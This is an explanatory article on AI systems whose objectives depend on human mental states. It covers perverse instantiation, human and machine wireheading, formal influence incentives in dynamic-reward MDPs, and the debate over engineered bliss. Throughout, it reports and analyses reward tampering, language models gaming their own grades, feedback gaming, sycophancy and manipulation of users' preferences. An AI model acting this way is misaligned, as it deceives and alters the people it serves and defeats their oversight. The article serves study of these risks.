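# Optimizers that maximize human mental states and the risk of engineered bliss

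## What it means to optimize a human state of mind

An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on an objective, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. Some objectives, called mental-state objectives here, depend on what people feel, want or approve of. Examples are a music service's objective of getting high ratings and a future machine's objective of making humanity happy. An optimizer with a mental-state objective could raise its score by improving people's lives, but it could also alter the people themselves through drugs, electrodes, flattery or a change in what they want. The extreme case is engineered bliss, which is intense or lasting pleasure produced by acting directly on a person, without the events that normally cause it.

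The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the best-known version of the worry in *Superintelligence*. Programmers give a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) the final goal "make us smile", expecting it to use jokes and good company. The AI instead paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles, because this is easier than amusing them and works on everyone. If the programmers anticipate this and forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles, according to a summary of the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). If they change the goal to "make us happy", the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them switched on.

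Bostrom calls these outcomes *perverse instantiation*, meaning that the system achieves the goal as written, but in a way its programmers did not foresee and would have rejected. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, traces the idea to genies and King Midas. One commenter there notes that a genie twists the wish on purpose, whereas an optimizer violates the unstated part of a request only as a side effect of achieving the stated part. On Bostrom's account, this can happen even if the AI fully understands what the programmers meant, because its goal is to make people happy, not to carry out the programmers' intentions.

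Bliss is one of several possible bad outcomes. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists two others for the goal of making all people happy, which are forced lobotomies and killing everyone so that nobody is left to be unhappy. All these scenarios assume a system with enormous power over human bodies. They illustrate how a goal's wording can differ from what was intended, but they don't show how likely anyone is to build such a system.

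### Why designers use proxies

Bostrom traces the difficulty to programming. No computer language has "happiness" as a built-in term, so a programmer who wants to use the concept must define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. Defining happiness with other abstract words is not enough. In practice, designers therefore choose a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

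The same problem arises for goals that don't involve minds. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples, clips 20 nanometres long or clips in a simulated world would count for a machine told to maximize paperclips. Designers today can also train the scoring rule on human judgements instead of writing it out, an option that Bostrom's passage leaves aside. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as common practice because good scoring rules are hard to write from scratch. But a learned rule is still a stand-in for what the designer wants. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the machine actually receives, and they analyse how the two can differ.

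A mental-state objective differs from other objectives because the person whose state is measured also judges the result. The owner of a machine that miscounts paperclips can still notice the error and complain, but a machine that alters its owner's mind may also alter the owner's ability or desire to object.

### Four targets

Discussions of "maximizing happiness" often conflate four targets: outward signs of happiness, reports of it, brain signals and the experience itself. An optimizer can cheat in a different way on each target.

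An *outward sign* is something an observer or a sensor can detect, such as a smile, a laugh or a click. An optimizer can cheat by producing the sign without the feeling. The easiest step in Bostrom's sequence already exists in mild form. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an experiment at Essex in which researchers used electric current to make 47 people smile, timing the onset to the millisecond. They used a modernized version of a method that the French physician Duchenne de Boulogne developed in the nineteenth century. Research on facial feedback supports a small effect of facial expression on emotion, but that effect falls far short of happiness. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that AI learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as a reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepted that such a system might alter humans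 to increase their expressions of happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's more extreme objection is that a system that counts smiles could fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces and leave no people. Clicks have a milder form of this problem because they record what people choose, which, as Aliman and Kester note, can differ from how the chosen thing feels to the person who gets it.

A *report* is a rating, a thumbs-up or an answer to a survey. It depends on the person's own judgement, so a twitching muscle will not produce it, but flattery, pressure or a lie may. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study of language models trained on users' ratings, uses the term *feedback gaming* for manipulating users into giving feedback that raises the system's reward without benefiting them. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting interference,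 such as changing the user's preferences. The paper grants that the same behaviour can fit either description mathematically, but the distinction matters because a user who was tricked into a good rating may later regret it, whereas one whose preferences have changed may sincerely stand by it.

A *brain signal* seems to measure a state of mind more directly than facial expressions or speech do. Some medical devices already use brain signals to guide treatment. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an adjustable pulse generator stimulates the brain through implanted electrodes. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes adaptive versions for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, in which neural markers guide the stimulation from moment to moment. These systems target movement rather than mood. If an engineer built the same loop around a marker of pleasure, cheating would mean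 driving the marker to its ideal value without producing the pleasure that normally accompanies it. The marker might, for instance, follow craving more closely than enjoyment.

Now suppose that an instrument could measure experience itself perfectly. Frozen smiles, coaxed ratings and brain signals that no longer track feeling would score nothing. Electrodes in the pleasure centres would still get the highest possible score, because the person really would be in bliss, and no improvement in the instrument would reveal a fault. Anyone who still calls the result a failure needs a standard other than how the person feels. *Book Review*, an essay on Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, takes this point further by adding artificial meaning to the artificial pleasure. The recipient would then feel that life was profound as well as delightful, but the suspicion that this is cheating would remain.

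Even a perfect instrument for measuring happiness would not determine how to combine its readings. For example, a system that maximizes average happiness among the living can raise its score by killing unhappy people.

### Wireheading in people and in machines

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. It originally meant direct stimulation of the reward system in an animal or a person. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy extends the term to drugs and counterfeit money, arguing that in each case someone gets the reward without doing the useful work. Yampolskiy also claims that direct stimulation, unlike drugs, does not cause tolerance (a weaker effect after repeated use of the same dose), but provides no measurements to support this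 empirical claim. People could also wirehead themselves without AI, and *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* treats that prospect as a global risk in its own right.

Computer scientists also use the word "wireheading" for a machine that tampers with its own reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as manipulating the measurement process instead of doing the task, and they give a short proof of when it yields more reward than honest work. In the proof, rewards range from 0 to 1, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Tampering is always available and always yields 1, while honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. Tampering forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least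 1 − *r*. Africa and Ting then trained two small language models whose reward was the grade they gave themselves. On summarization, one model's reward rose close to the maximum while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when an external measure set the reward.

Machines can also tamper when doing so brings them less reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave software agents a set of artificial needs, rewarded them for relieving those needs, and added a button that reset the needs at once. In a task that required finding a key and opening a door, agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet an agent that neglected the task could earn at most 0.75 per episode, and in every layout Metoyer sampled, some route that solved the task earned more, so the agents had failed to learn the better policy. A penalty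 of 0.1 per press restored success in every run. The argument from Bostrom's scenario is about what an objective rewards most, which can differ from what a trained system ends up doing.

No human feeling changes in either experiment. The two senses of wireheading overlap only when a machine's reward depends on a person. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) states that the wireheading then occurs in the user and not in the AI. Yampolskiy likewise imagines machines that "wirehead humanity" into contentment with the world as it is, so the machines don't have to improve it.

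The difference matters in practice. Engineers who make a machine's reward register impossible to overwrite have stopped it from tampering with its own reward, but implanting electrodes in its users may still be the best way for it to get a high reward without tampering. Conversely, a machine that controls its own register no longer needs to make anyone happy to get a high score. From here on, "wireheading" means the human kind unless a machine is named.

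### Liking and wanting

*Liking* is the pleasure a reward gives when it is received. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, liking depends on small and easily disrupted brain circuits, which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

*Wanting* is the pull towards a reward. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, attribute it to dopamine systems deep in the brain and argue that in some people drugs sensitize these systems for a long time, which strengthens the pull without increasing the enjoyment. Wanting in this sense is narrower than ordinary desire and need not involve a conscious goal. Edmund Rolls criticizes the separation of wanting from pleasure. In his theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the pursuit of a reward and the emotion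 on receiving it both follow from a single specification of the goal. If Robinson and Berridge are right, an optimizer that measures success by how often people come back for more could produce craving and very little bliss.

### Three theories of well-being

*Hedonism* holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering by biological means, holds that value is a kind of experience and that biology can maximize it. For a hedonist, real and lasting engineered bliss is a success. But strictly maximizing pleasure would be bad for humans, according to an argument that *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) takes from Bostrom. A strict maximizer would convert matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure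 per kilogram and second, and human brains are far from that arrangement. Bostrom's proposed compromise would keep a preserve for humanity, such as the Milky Way, and give up almost everything else to hedonium.

*Desire-satisfaction theories* hold that a person's life goes well when what they want actually happens, whether or not they feel that it has. Making a mother feel that her son is safe does not satisfy her desire for him to be safe. Electrodes that produce pleasure therefore do not satisfy anyone who wants more than pleasure. But an optimizer can also change a person's desires until they want only the stimulation. Whether that counts as satisfaction depends on which desires take priority: those the person had before the change, those they have after it, or those they would have if fully informed.

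*Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Pleasure may be one of these goods, but not the only one. Aliman and Kester similarly use a measure from psychology that combines positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, and they find it implausible that electrodes or lobotomies would satisfy it. They add that a better goal is not enough, because an AI told to make all people flourish might secretly reduce the population to a few who do.

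### What different kinds of evidence can settle

For a precisely stated mental-state objective and set of actions, a formal proof can establish whether the objective favours altering people, but not whether a trained system would find the alteration. Experiments that train language models on people's reactions address that gap directly. However, these models act through words and are trained to obtain a rating, so the experiments are more relevant to manipulation than to bliss.

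Whether direct brain stimulation produces bliss, and for how long, is a question for biology and medicine. Researchers can control the dose and site of stimulation in laboratory animals, but they must infer pleasure from behaviour, and an animal that presses a lever without rest may want the stimulation without liking it much. Human patients can describe what they feel, though case reports cover very few people, most of them ill. Clinical trials of deep brain stimulation (DBS) follow more patients under better controls. The doctors who run them aim to relieve disease, however, so a trial without lasting euphoria does not prove that nobody could engineer it. Long-run happiness surveys measure hedonic adaptation, the partial or full return of happiness towards its earlier level after a change in life. These surveys are informative about marriage, money and disability, but only indirectly about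 electrodes, because current applied to the brain might bypass whatever causes the return.

None of this settles whether lasting bliss would be good for the person who has it. Thought experiments can separate pleasure from the things that usually accompany it, and surveys can record how many people would give up those things for pleasure. But if most people refuse, they could be mistaken or just attached to the life they know, as a hedonist will argue.

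## The formal argument that changing the person can raise the score

Researchers usually describe a machine that makes a series of decisions with a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations the machine can face), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives every step a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the machine got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the *horizon*:

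E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over random outcomes. For a music service, the state could be what a listener has heard so far, the action the next song, and the reward the listener's rating.

An ordinary MDP uses a fixed reward function. This works for chess, because the definition of winning doesn't change during a game, but people's standards shift. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on such shifts. Adolescents put more weight on novelty and social approval than older adults do, hunger changes how impatient people are, and people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

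*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP to cover this case. Its *dynamic-reward MDP* adds a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), so one person can score the same event differently at different times. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

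The reward function for a given θ is, roughly, what the best available technique would learn by asking the person in that state to evaluate events. That technique would pick up moods and mistaken beliefs as well as settled preferences, so θ can change without a change in the person's deepest values. The framework also applies to pleasure. If the reward is how good a moment feels, then giving someone a drug or stimulating their brain with an electrode is an action that changes θ.

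### Real-time reward and influence

Once a person has several reward functions, the total reward is undefined until someone decides which θ scores which step. *Real-time reward* scores each moment by the judgement of the person as they are at that moment:

E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) ]

Scoring each moment by the person living through it seems a natural way to maximize happiness, since that person is the one who feels it. Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems already optimize something close to this. These systems learn by trial and error to maximize total engagement, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

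In the paper's main example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30 and exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy for real-time reward is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

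People also change without any machine, so the definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine can do nothing, and they compare every policy with π₀, the policy of always doing nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the person's successive cognitive states under that policy:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy optimal for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's natural course unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

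This definition covers accidental side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, and good changes as well as bad ones, so a machine that teaches algebra counts as influencing its pupil. The baseline can be hard to define, because it is unclear what a news feed that does nothing would show. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) approximates it with a recommender that picks items at random.

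### When the original and the altered person disagree

As he is now, Bob would want the machine never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later became a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. A dynamic-reward MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. In symbols, no policy π maximizes E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) ] for every reachable θ, with θ held fixed over the whole run.

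The mathematics does not settle whether Bob is right before or after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second example that has the same states, actions and rewards. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an artificial personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she is energized she wants the trainer to keep nudging her. Many people who object to Bob's conversion would think the trainer was helping Diana. A person who dreads electrodes beforehand and is delighted with them afterwards could fit the same numbers, so the formal argument cannot resolve the disagreement between a hedonist and a critic of engineered bliss.

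An influence incentive can also exist when the original and altered person agree on what the machine should do. In another of the paper's examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and alteration at 0, while the altered person scores inaction at 25 and alteration at 20, so both prefer inaction. Yet the policy that maximizes real-time reward alters the person at every step except the last, because the altered person scores both actions higher. A drug that made everything seem wonderful could have this effect.

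The result depends on adding scores from different cognitive states as if they were on one scale. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute such comparisons, and they would respect the person's unanimous preference for inaction. A hedonist could reply that, if the numbers measure pleasure, the altered life contains more of it and the person is wrong about what is good for them. In either case, the optimizer still has an incentive to change the person. Treating θ as part of the state and using a single reward function that takes it into account doesn't remove this incentive, because on the simplest reading that is real-time reward in different notation.

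### Theorem 1

Bob's case is one example with convenient numbers. Theorem 1 in the same paper covers a whole class of cases, which meet the following conditions:

- The process has finitely many states and exactly two reward functions, one for the original person and one for the altered person.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The person changes only if the machine takes a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
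- The change is irreversible.

Let B be the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve without altering the person. Let A be the long-run average that some policy achieves after altering the person, as the altered person judges it. According to the theorem, if A is greater than B, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

A machine could go straight to the state where it can alter the person, alter them, and then follow the policy that earns A per step. The preparation may be slow and the person may hate the alteration, but these lower the score only once. Their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so the plan's average approaches A. A policy that leaves the person alone averages at most B in the long run, so at a long enough horizon, altering the person earns a higher total, by more than ε times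 H. Because the process is finite, there are only finitely many rival policies, so some horizon is long enough for alteration to beat them all. No policy that leaves the person alone can then be optimal.

Assuming certainty and irreversibility keeps the proof short, but the phenomenon doesn't depend on them. Bob reverts to his old self whenever the machine stops, and real-time reward still favours converting him. The most important assumption is that A is greater than B. The theorem shows what follows for this objective if someone can put a human being into a state with a lastingly higher score, but it doesn't show that anyone can.

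### A worked example

Suppose that a machine can help a person in ordinary ways. The help scores 5 a day and leaves the person's cognitive state on its natural course. Alternatively, the machine can alter the person on day one. The person hates this and scores the day at −20, but the altered person scores every later day at 10. These numbers are invented for illustration. The totals over H days are:

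- Ordinary help: 5H
- Alteration: −20 + 10(H − 1) = 10H − 30

Alteration falls 25 points behind on day one, then recovers 5 points each day. The two options are level at 30 after six days. Alteration leads by 40 to 35 after seven days and stays ahead over any longer horizon.

If the original person also judges the altered days, at −20 each, alteration totals −20H and never has the highest score. The only change is whose judgement counts; the machine's powers and the altered person's feelings are the same as before. This is not a general remedy, however, since Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the judge and found a weakness in each.

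Under real-time reward, the original person might try to block the alteration by exaggerating and giving day one a much lower score. For a horizon of 100 days, that score would have to be below −490. But the altered person could exaggerate too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no stable outcome.

Next, suppose that the altered person's score fades by 10% a day, from 10 to 9 to 8.1. The total for alteration is then −20 + 100(1 − 0.9ᴴ⁻¹), which never reaches 80, while the total for ordinary help keeps growing. Alteration doesn't win at shorter horizons either. Its daily score is higher than that of ordinary help only through day eight, and by then it has made up only about 17 of the 25 points it lost on day one.

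With slower fading, the result depends on the horizon. At 5% a day, altering the person gives the higher score only at horizons from 8 to 23 days.

| Horizon (days) | Ordinary help | Alteration, no fading | Alteration, judged by the original person | Alteration, fading 10% a day | Alteration, fading 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | −120 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
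| 7 | 35 | 40 | −140 | 26.9 | 33.0 |
| 8 | 40 | 50 | −160 | 32.2 | 40.3 |
| 15 | 75 | 120 | −300 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| 30 | 150 | 270 | −600 | 75.3 | 134.8 |

If an optimizer can stop the fading, alteration can again become the higher-scoring option. Suppose the score fades by 10% a day until day seven and the optimizer then holds it at that day's level, about 5.9. Alteration then scores higher over horizons of 17 days or more. If the optimizer prevents any fading, alteration scores higher from seven days, as before. Real-time reward therefore favours stopping the fading, perhaps by increasing the dose or changing whatever in the brain weakens the effect.

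So far, the calculation has assumed that ordinary help keeps its full value forever, which may be unrealistic. If the 5 points from help also fade by 10% a day, alteration again scores higher over horizons of seven days or more. The comparison depends on whether the effect of direct alteration fades faster than the effect of ordinary improvements in life. The rates of tolerance and hedonic adaptation are therefore central, and they have to be measured because they can't be derived mathematically.

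### How the horizon affects the incentive

In the example without fading, a machine that looks no more than five days ahead has no reason to alter anyone. This suggests making machines short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues found that some earlier researchers recommended short horizons, while others gave cases where a longer horizon removes an incentive. They reconciled these views by identifying three separate effects of the horizon.

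A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes at least 50 steps, a system trained over 20 steps cannot complete the change during training. Shortening the horizon eliminates slow methods but leaves quick ones.

A longer horizon also gives the machine more time to recover the reward it gives up while it alters the person. If too few steps remain, it cannot recover the loss. This is the effect behind Theorem 1 and the seven-day threshold.

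The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include the later losses that influence causes. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the service less later. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose the headline, but one that also counts the following weeks may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also give an example with fading rewards, where doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. At shorter horizons the later rewards don't make up for the initial losses, and at longer ones the continuing decline outweighs the gains.

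Some influence raises the score immediately, so shortening the horizon cannot remove every incentive to influence the person. The one-day optimizer in the worked example leaves the person alone only because day one scores −20. A drug that pleased the person within minutes might score above 5 on the first day, and the same optimizer would then administer it. Lengthening the horizon is not safe either. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical service whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which makes encouraging addiction optimal.

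*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about machines trained on immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be. Such a machine has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary long-horizon training creates one. The machine still has an incentive to control its present reward and the overseer's approval. The method cannot prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step.

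In simulations by Carroll and colleagues in 2022, a long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. On the study's measure of unwanted change, the long-horizon system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system with a penalty for shifting preferences. The simulated users followed an assumed model of how preferences change, so the percentages are not estimates for any real platform.

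It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a video service always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session, and regularly retrains its predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that this repeated retraining amounts to a standard method for long-horizon learning, even though each recommendation looks like a single-step choice. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the service would converge on the same policy as a system designed to plan over the long term.

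Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a similar problem in a simple test. A learner played rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self and was supposed to maximize only the current round's reward. A learner with that goal should always defect, since cooperation helps only its future self, but some learning methods produced cooperation. One method trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, which favoured learners whose earlier choices had improved their later results.

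### From an incentive to a trained system

The theory doesn't establish how easily a machine can alter people. Carroll and colleagues chose the rewards and transitions in their examples, which they present as proof that failures can exist, with no estimate of how often they occur. They also assume that every reward function, and the way each action changes θ, is known in advance. A real system would have to learn both from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues wrote in their 2022 study that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". For engineered bliss, it is unknown whether any drug, electrode or other intervention can keep A above B in a human being, and for how long.

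A trained system also may not do what its objective rewards. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Theorem 1 establishes only that an incentive is present. The learner may never discover the behaviour, or may find another way to score well that is easier to learn.

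Simulations show that a learner can cross this gap. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed simulated users' preferences. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service and found that adding the replace-the-worst selection step made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, although the performance measure stayed the same. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such an effect but gives little evidence of how large it would be among real readers. Later experiments test the same step with language models, which are more capable.

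A system that earns high reward may not be aiming at reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. It argues that people should not assume a common family of training methods produces such an agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes rival predictions that a trained system will pursue reward itself, acquire a collection of context-dependent habits, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three could produce behaviour that scores well in training, so high scores do not show which one a system has.

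A chatbot can produce flattering answers during training, and high ratings can then strengthen the habit whether or not the system represents reward as a goal. But a system that has never operated an electrode has received no reward for doing so. To arrive at that method, it would have to generalize from other behaviour or work out by planning that electrodes would raise its score.

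## Whether an intelligent system would mistake bliss for what people want

Critics of the engineered-bliss scenario often object that a machine intelligent enough to rewire humanity should also understand that nobody wanted it to. People have debated this objection since at least 2003, and much of the early debate was about one proposal by Bill Hibbard.

### Smiles and smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) thought that laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's, were too ambiguous to be safe, and worried that a machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness, and engineers would hard-wire this ability into more capable machines and use it to reward everything else those machines learn. Hibbard also suggested rewarding predicted future happiness and measures such as health and wealth.

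In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list that a machine built to maximize human happiness could meet its goal with "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. He thought the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions using a model of the world. Its model would link happiness to family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and drug addiction to unhappiness. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

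This example assumes what Hibbard needed to show. A husband who cares about his wife treats her voice as evidence of how she is, so a recording is no use to him. A machine that gets its reward from the sound itself has no such reason to reject the recording, even if it models marriage well. Hibbard pointed out that babies start with simple values such as warmth and milk, which grow into a rich attachment to their mothers. But human brains evolved to develop this way, and a machine might not develop the same way as it learns.

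In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He noted that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

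Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but said this was different from classifying them as people would wish. A machine can tell two images apart by detecting any difference between them, but to classify them it needs a criterion for which ones count as happiness, and the images don't contain that criterion. If there are n possible images, there are 2ⁿ ways to divide them into "happy" and "not happy". For black-and-white images 256 pixels square, n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and the training examples label only a tiny fraction of these images.

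Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the problem with a possibly untrue story about a neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but only because it had learned to recognize the weather: the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same photographs.

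By then, Hibbard had abandoned hard-wired recognition. In an email of 7 June 2006, he proposed a machine that keeps learning what human happiness is. It would be rewarded for its judgements about who was happy when people agreed with them, and for its behaviour when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard replied on 15 June that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for agreeing with people, would learn how humans categorize things, and that humans agree almost unanimously that a smiley face isn't a human being. A machine could plausibly learn this, but it would still have an incentive to manufacture agreement.

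Hibbard also challenged Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the proposal, in which the machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human does. It also counts the dead as maximally unhappy, gives extra weight to unhappiness, and models what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed these conditions as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They rule out smiley faces and killing the unhappy, but they don't clearly rule out electrodes, because people in lasting bliss would be alive, human and happy. *Magical Categories* similarly argues that even with a perfect concept of a human smile, a powerful machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles. The smiley-face argument is therefore a poor guide to engineered bliss, where the machine may have classified everything correctly.

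### The genie and the dopamine drip

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) apply the argument to moral theories in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They imagine an unstoppable genie that gives someone fifty years to supply it with moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it the Golem Genie, after a creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told. A golem told to polish a dish, for example, polishes it until it is as thin as paper. The genie has enormous power, but it recognizes only precise specifications and lacks the common sense that people use to fill the gaps.

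Suppose the specification defines pleasure as some neuroscientists do, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to every sensation, or rebuild people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground produces that much gloss. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a goal of satisfying desires would work no better. One person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's desires conflict, so a machine could score higher by changing everyone's desires until they wanted only to lie on the ground.

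Muehlhauser and Helm assume that their genie takes instructions literally. Their thought experiment shows what a literal maximizer with vast power might do with various moral theories, but it doesn't show that engineers would build one. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a version for general readers in *The New Yorker* in 2012, writing that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on "an intravenous dopamine drip". The drip represents bliss only loosely, since there is evidence that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking.

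### Loosemore's objection

The most detailed attack on these scenarios, Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), takes its name from Marcus's example. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know how its own reasoning can go wrong. It would know that abstract concepts such as happiness have unclear boundaries, and that new information can overturn old beliefs. It would also know that its probabilities may contain errors, and that its conclusions can depend on where limited resources forced it to stop searching.

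Suppose the machine concludes it should put everyone on a drip, and its programmers object that this plan results from a design error. The machine knows that it is capable of such errors and has strong evidence that this is one. To go ahead, it would have to treat its conclusion as correct regardless of the evidence. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argues that no coherent, intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction between this assumption and its knowledge that it can make mistakes.

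A longer version of Loosemore's paper adds that a machine ignoring overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence on other occasions. It argues that a machine that had reasoned this badly throughout its development could hardly have become superintelligent.

Loosemore also blames the kind of machine that the scenarios assume, which reasons with explicit logical statements and maximizes a number. In such a machine, one badly written goal can make the whole system fail. Loosemore proposes an alternative, "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy large numbers of weak constraints. The system's values would be spread across it in the same way. A plan to make people happy would have to fit with everything else the system had learned, such as the fact that people hate being restrained, so there would be no single point of failure. Loosemore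 says that no generally intelligent machines of the logical kind exist, while the world's roughly seven billion human beings are all swarm intelligences.

Designers could also require the machine to consult its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult people first would rewire them before asking. It would do so only if its designers had ranked efficiency above consultation, which nothing forces them to do.

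### Knowing what the makers meant

The main reply to Loosemore is that a machine can know what its makers meant without having any motive to do it. A machine whose goal is to maximize pleasure can doubt all its beliefs, including its belief that the drip produces pleasure, and it can test the drip and change the plan if the test fails. The programmers' protest is evidence that they intended something else, but not that the drip fails to produce pleasure. The machine could accept everything they say and still have no reason to stop, unless it also has the goal of following their intentions. In an earlier email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI *is* the code, so nobody gives it the code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

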